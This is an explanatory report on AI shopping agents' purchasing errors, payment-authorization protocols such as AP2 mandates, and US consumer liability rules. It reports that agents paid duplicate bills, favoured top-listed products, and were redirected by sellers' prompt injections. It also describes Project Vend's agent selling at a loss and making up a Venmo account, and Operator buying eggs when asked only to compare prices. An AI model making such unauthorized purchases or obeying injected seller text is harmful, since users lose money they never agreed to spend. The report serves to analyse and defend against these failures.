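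When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But across five runs of each experiment, the agents accepted the first proposal to arrive 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. A business gained 10 to 30 times more from answering quickly than from making a better offer. When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

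*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in an ordinary shop page. Its simulator, ACES, showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash eight products in two rows of four and asked each model to pick one. The researchers shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and labels, and collected more than 3,700 choices per model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. A place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17% price increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

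Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom one, so a user who had learned to correct for the old bias would have had to learn to correct for the new one.

The same models followed explicit instructions about budget, color and brand almost perfectly, but were less reliable without them. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. Such misjudged purchases can waste money even within a spending limit. An agent with a $40 limit might buy a $38 filter from the top row when an equally good one costs $20 in the row below.

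Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the bias may have weakened. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, but the effect was smaller, and they were most likely to skip listings in the middle.

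Some current models also tend to recommend their own maker's product when asked for a coding agent. According to Latent Space, Anthropic's Fable and Opus models tend to recommend Claude Code, while OpenAI's Sol and Astra tend to recommend Codex. These were recommendations, not purchases, but an agent with a software budget could show the same bias in what it buys.

### Paying twice

Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway used in their test, so they have a stake in agents' payments. Their test is still the most direct evidence on current models because the agents spent real money, though only in tiny amounts. The agents bought financial data from simulated sellers, paying in USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit. Each agent had to stay within a budget, answer a question and file an expense report. Software compared the payments with the sellers' quotes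 and deliveries.

Of 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those involved a payment or budget error. The rest had other faults, such as a wrong final answer or an incorrect expense report. About a third of the tasks centered on traps set by sellers.

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a payment or budget error | Trap tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.8% | 0% | 96.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 0% | 100% |
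| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.8% | 0% | 96.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.5% | 0% | 96.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 5.0% | 76.9% |
| Beam 1.0 | 76.3% | 12.5% | 61.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 75.0% | 23.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.5% | 15.0% | 26.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.0% | 32.5% | 7.7% |

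Paying twice and paying more than the listed price were the most common failures, with 55 runs each. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

In one task, Sonnet and Opus each had a budget of $0.024 and had spent half of it when a seller billed them again for a document. Sonnet paid the extra $0.001. Opus refused and bought the document from another seller for $0.010. Sonnet failed the task but spent less in total, $0.013 against $0.022, so any spending cap that blocked its bad purchase would also have blocked Opus's purchase.

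An issuer would find it hard to catch this too, because it can see two equal charges at one merchant but can't tell a repeated bill from a second order. Single-use cards don't help if the agent can request another card. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing each bill with the agent's earlier receipts, which the agent platform is probably best placed to do.

An agent can buy a duplicate even when the seller is honest. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* describes an office marketplace where agents traded for employees, and one agent bought a snowboard identical to one its employee already owned. No seller had billed twice, so this was a misjudged purchase unless the employee had told the agent not to buy duplicates.

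### When sellers steer the agent

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses manipulate the agents. Some businesses claimed false credentials, invented popularity or spread fear about competitors. Others added text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, but under the strongest injection the manipulative restaurants received an average of 1.6 out of three payments. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often redirected every payment to the manipulator.

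Sellers can gain an advantage by rewording a product's description, without lying. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features, and ran 200 trials before and after each change. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the most successful one raised the share by 23.6 points.

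The newest models vary even more. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 trap tasks set by Chen and colleagues, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Across all 12 models, agents accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the seller's own listed price. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budgeting task but only about a quarter of the trap tasks, so an agent's record with honest shops may be a poor predictor of how it handles dishonest ones.

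People can also manipulate agents in conversation. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Anthropic later wrote that employees had goaded the agent into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The agent also made up an account on the payment service Venmo, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*.

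For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, rewrote the instructions, added tools and appointed a second AI agent as chief executive. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Because Anthropic changed so much at once, it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the newer models. A cap on purchases would have limited how many cubes the agent could order, but would not have stopped the agent from selling them too cheaply.

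A mandate is a record of what the user allowed. It could expose a purchase that a seller manipulated the agent into making, if that purchase falls outside what the user allowed. It offers little protection when it would have allowed a purchase from either the honest seller or the manipulative one.

### Which mistakes would a cap have stopped?

| Mistake | Kind of failure | Would a spending cap have stopped it? |
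|---|---|---|
| Eggs bought during a price comparison | Purchase outside the instructions | Only a cap below $31.43 |
| Item bought despite weak evidence or a poor match | Misjudged purchase, or outside the instructions if a written rule said to ask | No |
| Basket that exceeds the budget after fees | Purchase outside the instructions | Yes, if the cap matches the budget |
| Product without a feature that the agent assumed | Outside the instructions if the user recorded the feature, otherwise misjudged | No |
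| Worse offer accepted because it came first or stood higher | Misjudged purchase, or outside the instructions if it lacks something the user required | Only if the price exceeds the cap |
| Second payment for the same item | Merchant failure that the agent agreed to | Only if little of the budget is left |
| Price above the seller's own list | Merchant failure or misjudged purchase | Only if the price exceeds the cap |
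| Seller chosen for false credentials | Merchant failure | No |
| Seller chosen because of a prompt injection | Outside the instructions if they excluded the seller or product, otherwise misjudged | No, but a merchant lock might |

Unauthorized charges are missing from the table because none of these studies tested a stolen account or card number.

The payment errors are the hardest to classify. Billing twice for one item is normally the merchant's error, but the agent looked at the second bill and paid it, so the merchant can argue that the customer agreed. The merchant can make the same argument about a price above the list price, especially if it stated the price openly before the agent paid.

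### Anecdotes and missing rates

Few purchases by agents in 2026 are well documented. The most dramatic story is in Sujith's *OpenClaw agent bought an $8000 tutorial by mistake*. A user reportedly asked an agent built on OpenClaw to find learning resources on a machine learning topic, and it spent more than $8,000 on courses. Sujith calls the report confirmed but cites only a developer forum on Reddit. That makes it an anecdote, whereas the egg purchase is confirmed by a named user, a photograph of the carton and an admission from OpenAI. If the $8,000 story is true, it is one of the few cases where an ordinary spending limit would have prevented most of the loss.

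These stories can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many purchases agents made without incident. People in the payments industry expect trouble. At a Merchant Risk Council conference in London, in a session called *2026: The Year of the AI Agent Buying Spree*, Ben-Ami and Kaur (2026) describe the real challenge as honest mistakes, confused cardholders and buyer's remorse rather than traditional fraud. But no card network, issuer or agent platform appears to have published the share of agents' orders that users dispute.

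Test results can't show how often agents buy the wrong thing in real shops, partly because researchers choose how many traps to set. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, agents failed 34.3% of the tasks with traps and 10.5% of the others, or 18.2% overall. If only 5% of the tasks had contained traps, the same agents would have failed about 11.7% overall. Nobody knows what percentage of tasks in real shops contain traps. A single task could also involve several payments, so these rates don't give the chance that any one payment goes wrong.

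The best scores are also less certain than they look. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so a model that passed 79 of 80 tasks could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 93%. An agent that made a payment error in 3% of tasks, the invented rate used earlier to estimate a user's expected loss, would still have about a 9% chance of completing 80 tasks without a payment error.

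Even a published dispute rate would be an imperfect measure of agents' mistakes. It would miss wrong purchases that users don't notice, return to the shop or consider too small to pursue, and it would include some purchases that the agent got right but the user regretted. A useful figure would combine agents' orders, refunds and disputes with the users' original instructions, but no single company normally holds all of these.

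## What does the user approve, and what record is left?

A user can approve a finished cart, or approve an instruction and let the agent choose the cart later. The record of an approved cart names the product, while the record of an approved instruction contains only the conditions that someone wrote down. Software can enforce a condition only if it concerns something software can compare, such as a price or a product number.

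### From one cart to a standing rule

ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve every cart before the card network issues a payment token. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (2026). If the user approves a cart with the wrong refrigerator filter, the record lists that filter, its price and the user's consent. The record would help the user if the merchant shipped something else, but it would probably help the merchant if the user complained that the filter was the wrong one.

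OpenAI expects broader delegation later. An approval might then be as general as "household goods, up to $200, until the end of the month," and almost any filter would fall within it.

Stripe's Link wallet also asks the user about each purchase, but it relies more on the agent's description. According to Hill, the agent explains the transaction when it asks to spend. An agent that has misread a product page will probably repeat the mistake in its explanation, so a careful user would still check the shop's page.

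At launch, Link required a person to review every request. Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could act without further approval. The wallet limits in Stripe's documentation cap what an agent can spend, but setting a limit doesn't by itself allow the agent to skip the review.

Businesses can already let agents pay without a person's approval. With Stripe's Issuing for agents, a company decides when and how its agents move money, and Hill gives recurring purchases and payments to suppliers as examples. The record of such a payment consists of the card's rules, the payment request and any notes the company attached. That may be enough for a company that runs its own agent, because it can also save the agent's instructions and logs. A consumer normally depends on the agent platform for those.

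The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard, offers a compromise by halting only high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). It also records the terms the merchant offered and the terms the agent accepted. In Wagman's story of the $5,000 vacation, such a log could show whether the airline's agent had disclosed that the new fare excluded checked bags, which would help decide whether the airline was at fault.

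### Two mandates and a screen outside the agent's control

In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the merchant and the payment companies check the user's approval before any money moves. The approval is a digitally signed file called a mandate. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If someone alters the file after it is signed, the signature check fails.

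The first version of AP2 had one mandate for the user's request, one for the final basket and one for the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current version, 0.2, has two. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that the Checkout Mandate covers the items and goes to the merchant, while the Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the user's wallet provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor. Either mandate can be closed, applying to one particular cart, or open, setting conditions for a cart that doesn't exist yet.

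AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The agent may draft a mandate, but the user has to approve it on a "trusted surface," a screen that runs on fixed code instead of a language model. A bank's app, a phone's operating system or a separate part of the agent's own app could provide this screen.

### When the user is present

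Suppose the user is still holding the phone when the agent finds a filter for $38. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out what happens next.

The merchant signs the checkout, a file that lists the item and the price, and thereby commits to fulfilling the order. The agent picks a card from the user's wallet, drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface. The user reads the cart there and confirms with a fingerprint or face check, and the trusted surface then signs both mandates. Each mandate contains the same hash, a short code computed from the whole checkout file. The hash changes if anyone alters an item or a price.

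The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet provider, which verifies it and creates a payment token. The agent then sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, who compares the mandate with the current cart. If the price has risen to $42 since the user agreed, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must reject the mandate. The payment processor also checks that the payment belongs to this cart. Finally, the merchant and the processor each send a signed receipt.

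AP2 notes that an ordinary online checkout could often complete the same purchase, because the user approves the finished cart. The mandates add evidence that would be hard for either side to deny later.

### When the user is absent

In one of AP2's examples, a user tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes in the user's absence when the price drops below $100. The agent has to repeat back its interpretation of the request, and the user confirms it with a fingerprint or a similar check. The trusted surface then signs an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's secret key.

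In the sample files, the user allows the agent to buy one pair of gold sneakers in women's size 9 from one shop, for at most $200, within an hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199. It then signs the closed mandates and presents them with the open mandates the user approved.

The merchant checks that the items and the shop fit the open Checkout Mandate. The wallet provider, and the network if it takes part, check the amount and the payee against the open Payment Mandate. If their software doesn't recognize a condition, the condition counts as failed. The merchant or wallet provider can then bring the user back to approve the finished cart. A merchant can also require this approval if it isn't sure it can meet the request, for example because the request doesn't name a specific product.

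This lets the merchant decide whether it may make the sale, which is a conflict of interest. But the merchant has signed the checkout, so anyone who later obtains both files can repeat the comparison and prove it if the merchant ignored the user's conditions.

To prevent double purchases, AP2 also bars an agent from using an open mandate for a second cart unless a receipt shows that the merchant or payment company rejected the first. The agent's developer has to keep these receipts where the language model can't tamper with them. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates themselves, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If sellers demanded a new mandate for each payment, this rule could stop many of the repeated bills that agents paid in the test by Chen and colleagues.

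Mandates could also have stopped the $31.43 egg order. Fowler had asked only for a price comparison, so Operator would have had no Checkout Mandate to show. But this works only if the shop requires a mandate. Otherwise, an agent logged in to a grocery account with a saved card can order in the usual way.

### A cart, a flight and a really nice hotel

AP2 currently defines conditions for the merchant, the items and their quantities, the price, a total budget, the payment method, and how often and when the agent may pay. Developers can add others, but for each one they must specify a name, a data format and a method for deciding whether a purchase meets it.

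| Instruction | What a program can compare | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "This exact cart" | Every item, the quantity, the price and the merchant | Whether the cart suits the user |
| "Flights under $500 on these dates" | The price, and the dates if the airline's software supports such a condition | Whether the times, stops and fare terms are acceptable |
| "A really nice hotel" | The price, a list of named hotels or a minimum rating | Whether the hotel is really nice |

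When a user approves "this exact cart," the whole purchase can be checked against what they approved, because any change the merchant makes to the checkout also changes the hash. The sample checkout for the sneakers includes a 30-day return policy, so the record can also settle arguments about returns. But it can't help a user who approved the wrong size, just as it can't help the one who approved the blue shoes by mistake.

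The flight is harder to cover with AP2's standard conditions. The price condition handles the $500, but the date condition refers to the day of payment, not the day of travel. The conditions would therefore not have stopped an agent from booking Wagman's traveler on a flight for the wrong weekend, as long as it paid on time.

A developer could get around this by defining a new condition for travel dates, which would help only at airlines whose software recognizes it. Or the agent could search first, ask the user to approve a list of acceptable flights by their product numbers, and then buy whichever one falls below $500. A program can easily check whether a flight is on the list, but the user has to check that every flight on it leaves on the right day.

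The instruction is also ambiguous, since "under $500" could mean the price for one person or for the whole family, with or without checked bags. AP2 has no definition for refund terms, so a condition against nonrefundable fares would need its own. For now, the agent may be unable to book the tickets, since Constantin reports that United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from doing so.

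There is no method for checking whether a hotel meets a request for "a really nice hotel." The agent can replace the phrase with something software can check, such as a rating of at least 4.5 out of 5, but a hotel rated 4.6 may still be next to a building site. American Express excludes such subjective requests from its protection for agents' mistakes, which seems reasonable because two honest people could disagree about the same hotel.

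A list works better here too. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The agent could turn the seating requirement into a list of sections. It could likewise show the user five hotels and ask which ones are nice enough. The user then makes the judgment before the purchase, and the software only has to check that the agent booked one of the approved hotels. The drawback is that the user has to do most of the work of choosing a hotel when reviewing the five.

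### What the signature proves

AP2 requires a purchase to rest on a signed mandate, which is meant to prove what the user intended and so stop an agent from making things up and buying the wrong product. The signature proves only that the user approved the mandate, or at least that someone passed the check on the user's device, and that nobody has changed the mandate since. It doesn't prove that the agent understood the user, because the agent wrote the mandate, so calling it proof of intent claims too much.

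For example, a user asks for "a filter for my refrigerator." The agent finds a filter for a similar model, puts its product number into the mandate and asks for approval. The user doesn't know the right number and agrees. The merchant's and wallet provider's checks both succeed, so the user receives a filter that doesn't fit, and the signed mandate states that it was the right one. The security section of the same documentation is more realistic, saying only that the conditions limit the damage when the model chooses badly.

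The user's own words may be missing from the evidence. AP2 is designed to keep users' conversations with their agents private, and neither mandate has a standard field for the original request. A user who wants to show that the agent misread the request therefore needs the chat history. The agent platform usually holds that history, and the platform may be the company the user wants to blame.

In AP2, a mandate "signed by the user" can be signed in two ways. An outside company, such as the user's bank, can issue a digital credential that the trusted surface uses to sign. Alternatively, the agent platform can show the mandate to the user on its own screen and then sign with its own key, which it must keep away from the agent. If the user later denies having agreed, the proof of consent in this second arrangement comes from the platform's own system. A credential from the bank or another outsider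 is therefore clearly better evidence in disputes between users and platforms.

Some merchants may not distinguish between what the user wanted and what the agent ordered. Retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS.

### Recognizing the agent

A merchant that receives an order from software also needs to know whose software it is. Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with the internet company Cloudflare to help merchants tell approved agents from malicious bots. The agent signs its messages to the merchant. According to Visa, the signed information shows that a trusted agent wants to look up or buy a specific product, and whether the customer has an account or has dealt with the merchant before. The agent can also include payment data.

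This helps legitimate purchases get through fraud checks that would otherwise block them, and it makes it harder for a thief's bot to pose as a customer's agent. But a trusted agent can still buy the wrong item. Visa describes "agent intent" as what the agent is trying to do on the site, which may differ from what the customer asked for.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent covers the customer's side by recording what the customer intended to buy. Mastercard developed it with Google, and both it and AP2 went to the FIDO Alliance in May 2026, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol blog. The FIDO Alliance is the industry body that standardized passkeys, which replace passwords. If it produces a single format, merchants won't need different software for each network's record. EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, followed with a draft framework in September 2026. AP2's documentation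 already includes an example in which the user approves a purchase with an EMVCo payment credential, so the projects may work together. None of them makes it easier to check whether a purchase met a vague instruction such as "really nice".

### What the bank sees

In November 2026, panelists at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). An enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

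That would be a sensible rule for purchases outside the instructions, because the provider can do more than the shopper or the bank to prevent them. But someone first has to establish what the instructions were. If the bank sees only $38 and the name of an appliance shop, it can't tell an agent that ignored its instructions from a customer who has changed their mind. The attorney's rule would also leave the user responsible for misjudged purchases that were within the instructions.

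The panel also raised the risk that a shopping task could give an agent access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires. A payment token with a low limit prevents this but a record of the instruction doesn't, which is one reason to use both.

In September 2026, a group of six banks called for purchases by agents to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published a set of principles, apparently as part of the same initiative. But Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, points out that payment companies and other financial technology firms are already going ahead with the technology. So banks may have to work with records that other companies designed.

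AP2 would close only part of the gap. The Payment Mandate, which can reach the card network and the issuer, shows the payee, the amount and the hash of the checkout. The hash identifies the cart but doesn't reveal the items in it. To see them, the bank needs the Checkout Mandate from the merchant or the agent. AP2 has no automatic way to request it yet, although its designers say one would be very useful. The current version also doesn't set rules on how long companies must keep the files.

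### How much should the record contain?

Some of these omissions are deliberate. If every payment came with the user's full instruction, a bank that now sees only a pharmacy's name and an amount would learn about the customer's illness. The merchant could also misuse the instruction. A shop that knew the user would pay up to $200 for sneakers would have little reason to charge $150.

AP2 addresses this with selective disclosure. Software replaces parts of the mandate with coded entries, and the agent reveals to each company only the parts it needs. If the user approved five shops, each shop can confirm that it is on the list without learning the names of the other four. The software may also add decoy entries to hide the number of real ones. The price limit belongs in the Payment Mandate, which normally doesn't go to the merchant, but a merchant that processes its own payments would receive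 it.

The best compromise is probably to keep a detailed record and open it only when someone disputes the purchase. The record should include the user's original words, and the user should have a copy that doesn't depend on the platform. In a dispute over a filter, the bank would see the conversation about the filter but not last month's pharmacy order. AP2's separate mandates, joined by a hash, suit this well, but only if companies agree on who stores the files and who can request them.

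Besides reducing privacy, a detailed record takes work, because someone has to write the conditions. The agent can draft them, but the user still has to notice what is missing, and people seldom think of refund terms before they need a refund. If a careful instruction takes five minutes to write and check, and approving a cart takes 30 seconds, the instruction saves time only after ten purchases. It therefore makes sense for repeated purchases, such as groceries or office supplies. One of AP2's examples is a permission to pay once a month, up to 12 times. For a single purchase, such as a vacation, approving the cart is quicker.

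More detail also creates more chances for error. AP2's example of a price condition sets the maximum at 100.50, in a field that its documentation defines in whole cents. Software that took this figure literally would either reject it or cap the purchase at about a dollar, which would be harmless because it blocks the purchase. The reverse mistake, reading cents as dollars, would turn a $100 limit into $10,000, and a user who signed without looking closely would have approved it.

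Most users would do better with a few well-chosen conditions than with a long list. For the filter, the refrigerator's model number is more useful than any rule about merchants or payment dates, if someone checks that the filter fits. General rules, like the short lists that Shimizu and colleagues gave their models, can cover many kinds of purchases with little extra effort.

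## Which agent mistakes does US law let a consumer reverse?

Federal law protects consumers well against thieves and, if they pay by credit card, against merchants who don't deliver. It probably doesn't let them reverse a purchase their own agent got wrong, even when a signed mandate proves the agent broke its instructions. The outcome depends mostly on whether the user gave the agent access to the card, and much less on what the user asked it to buy.

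Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, while Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes both with official comments on how to apply them. A digital wallet that only stores the details of other accounts isn't a prepaid account, according to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, so someone who pays through ChatGPT Wallet should have the rights that come with the card they use.

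### Debit cards and bank transfers

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But the transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave that person the "access device" (a card, code or other means of starting transfers), an exclusion that matters a great deal for agents. The exclusion applies until the consumer tells the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized.

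Under the CFPB comments, a consumer is fully liable when someone they authorized, such as a family member or coworker, exceeds that authority. If a woman lends her brother a debit card to buy milk and he also buys a $300 jacket, the bank owes her nothing. A user whose agent makes a similar purchase is probably in the same position.

Telling the bank protects the consumer only against later transfers. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* lets consumers give notice in person, by phone or in writing. Notice counts once they have taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no employee reads the message. Disconnecting the agent in the platform's settings isn't enough, because the bank may never hear about it. A user who tells the bank that an agent may spend up to $40 probably still bears the loss if it spends $60, because the exclusion for transfers by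 someone the consumer gave access to lasts until the consumer withdraws that person's authority.

If a thief makes the transfer, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly the consumer reports it. Someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. After two days, the limit is $500. The consumer's loss is unlimited for transfers that take place more than 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing the first theft, if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented them.

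*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives an example in which a thief steals a debit card on January 1 and the owner knows at once. The thief takes $100 on January 2 and $600 on January 6. The bank sends a statement on January 30. The thief takes another $400 on April 10, and the owner calls the bank the next day. The owner can be liable for $900, made up of $50 of the first transfer, $450 of the second and all of the third. People who leave their shopping to an agent may check their statements less often, so they could more easily miss the 60-day deadline for reporting unauthorized transfers.

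Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a consumer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. A user who pastes a debit card number into a chat with an agent is therefore still protected if a thief steals the number from the chat. But the protection doesn't cover an unwanted purchase the agent itself makes with the number, because the user furnished the access device to the agent.

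The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* gives a consumer 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing an error to report it, orally or in writing. The bank then has 10 business days to decide. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases, if it credits the account with the disputed money within those 10 business days. If it suspects an unauthorized transfer, it may hold back up to $50 of this provisional credit. Once the bank finds an error, it has one business day to correct it.

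Regulation E covers a fixed list of errors, which doesn't include problems with the goods. *Credit and Debit Card Issuers' Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants* (Benton, 2016) traces this to 1978, when Congress passed the law behind the regulation and shoppers couldn't yet use debit cards in stores. If a $38 filter never arrives, a debit card user can't use Regulation E to get the money back from the bank. They have to ask the merchant for a refund or rely on the card network's chargeback rules, which are separate from the law.

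Regulation E covers an "incorrect" transfer, such as a merchant accidentally charging a card twice. It's less clear whether it covers an agent paying the same bill twice, as agents often did in the test by Chen and colleagues. The bank sent exactly the amount the agent told it to send, so it can say that the transfer was correct and only the decision behind it was wrong. But the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns banks that they might bear the risk of such mistakes, and lists incorrect transfers among the errors for which banks can be liable. Under Benton's reading, the error has to be in the transfer and not in the purchase, which makes bank liability unlikely for a wrong filter but more plausible for a duplicate payment.

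### Credit cards

Regulation Z defines authority broadly. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a credit card charge is unauthorized if the person who made it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it.

Actual authority comes from what the cardholder told the agent. Implied authority covers what the task reasonably requires, such as paying for delivery along with the filter. Apparent authority comes from what the cardholder's behavior leads an outsider, usually the merchant, to believe. An agent can therefore have apparent authority to buy something the cardholder told it not to buy. State law determines whether any of these exists, so the answer may differ between states.

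If a charge really is unauthorized, the cardholder is liable for at most $50, and for nothing charged after telling the issuer. Online, the cardholder usually owes nothing, because the issuer can impose liability only if it provided a way to identify the cardholder, such as a signature or fingerprint. A card number typed into a website doesn't count, even with the expiration date and security code.

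Credit card users also have rights against merchants who get an order wrong. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* treats a charge as a billing error if the consumer didn't accept the goods or services, or the merchant didn't deliver them as agreed. This covers late delivery, delivery to the wrong address, and delivery of the wrong item or quantity, but not complaints about the quality of goods the consumer has accepted.

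The consumer has to send the issuer written notice within 60 days after it sends the first statement with the charge, but doesn't have to contact the merchant first. The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and finish its investigation within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. Until then, the consumer can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report it as delinquent. If the issuer credits the account, it can't take the credit back because of new evidence for the merchant that it finds after the deadline.

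The words "as agreed" matter for agents' purchases because the merchant agreed to the agent's order. A merchant that ships the filter the agent ordered has therefore delivered as agreed, even if the user asked the agent for a different one.

Consumers have slightly more scope to argue that the goods were "not accepted." The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* expects consumers who simply dislike what their agent chose to present the problem as a failure of acceptance or delivery. But the CFPB's example is a consumer who refuses goods because they don't comply with the contract, and a correctly shipped filter does comply. Still, a user who notices the mistake in time would do better to refuse the parcel, because opening it and installing the filter may forfeit the right to claim that the goods were not accepted.

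How the agent pays can also remove the consumer's right to reverse a charge. When the payment goes through an intermediary, the right applies only if the card issuer extends the credit at the time of the purchase and for the same amount. A consumer who loads $200 from a credit card into an agent's wallet doesn't have this right if the agent uses the wallet to buy a $38 filter a week later and the filter never arrives. A wallet that charges the card $38 at checkout avoids the problem.

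Regulation Z also lets cardholders raise against the issuer most claims they have against the merchant. They must have tried in good faith to settle the dispute with the merchant. The purchase must cost more than $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address, though these limits don't apply in some cases, such as when the issuer and the merchant are the same company. State law determines where an online purchase took place. The claim can't exceed what the cardholder still owes for the purchase when they first complain, so someone who has already paid the bill gets nothing under this rule.

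Suppose an agent buys a $300 vacuum cleaner from a shop in the user's state, and it breaks after a week. The user has accepted it, so the billing error rule for goods no longer helps. But if the shop refuses to fix or replace it and the user hasn't paid the card bill, the user can raise the claim with the issuer and withhold the $300. The user couldn't do this for a $38 filter that falls apart, because it costs too little for the rule to apply.

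These rights apply only when the user already has a claim against the merchant. If the vacuum cleaner works but the agent chose one too heavy for the user to lift, the user usually has no such claim.

### Does the agent's purchase count as authorized?

A merchant who delivers what the agent ordered has done nothing wrong, so the user's best hope is to show that the purchase was unauthorized. The argument against the user goes as follows:

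1. The user gave the agent, or the platform that runs it, a means of payment.
2. The user also gave it authority to make at least some purchases.
3. Under the CFPB's comments on both regulations, someone who lends a card and gives authority to use it is liable for charges beyond that authority until they tell the bank that the authority has ended.
4. The user hadn't told the bank before the agent made the purchase.
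5. The user is therefore liable, whatever the instructions were.

Goodwin considers this "largely settled" between users and banks, but the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) calls it "at best, unclear" whether permission for an AI agent to buy things amounts to authority under Regulation Z. The association's doubt carries more weight because it represents retail banks, which would benefit if Goodwin were right.

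**Software may not be a person.** Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization. The user could dispute the first premise by arguing that an AI agent is neither, so the user never furnished the card to a "person" and the exclusion doesn't apply.

But this reply seems to fail whether the user or the company that runs the agent is treated as making the transfer. An unauthorized transfer also has to come from a *person* other than the consumer. If the agent is only a tool, the user made the transfer with it, just as someone who sets a wrong date in a banking app makes the resulting payment. If the person is instead the company that runs the agent, the transfer fits the definition, but the exclusion also applies because the user gave that company access to the card.

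A debit card user might do better with a narrower argument, that the card network furnished the access device, not the user, because the network issues ChatGPT Wallet's payment tokens. The bank would reply that the user added the card to the wallet so that agents could pay with it. That reply seems stronger, at least if the user approved the purchase. The user would have a much better case if a fault in the wallet released a token without approval.

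The second premise is weakest when the user asked only for information and gave the agent no authority to buy. The CFPB's comments concern a person who has authority to make some payments and exceeds it, like the brother who goes out for milk. Operator had no permission to pay for anything when it bought Fowler's eggs.

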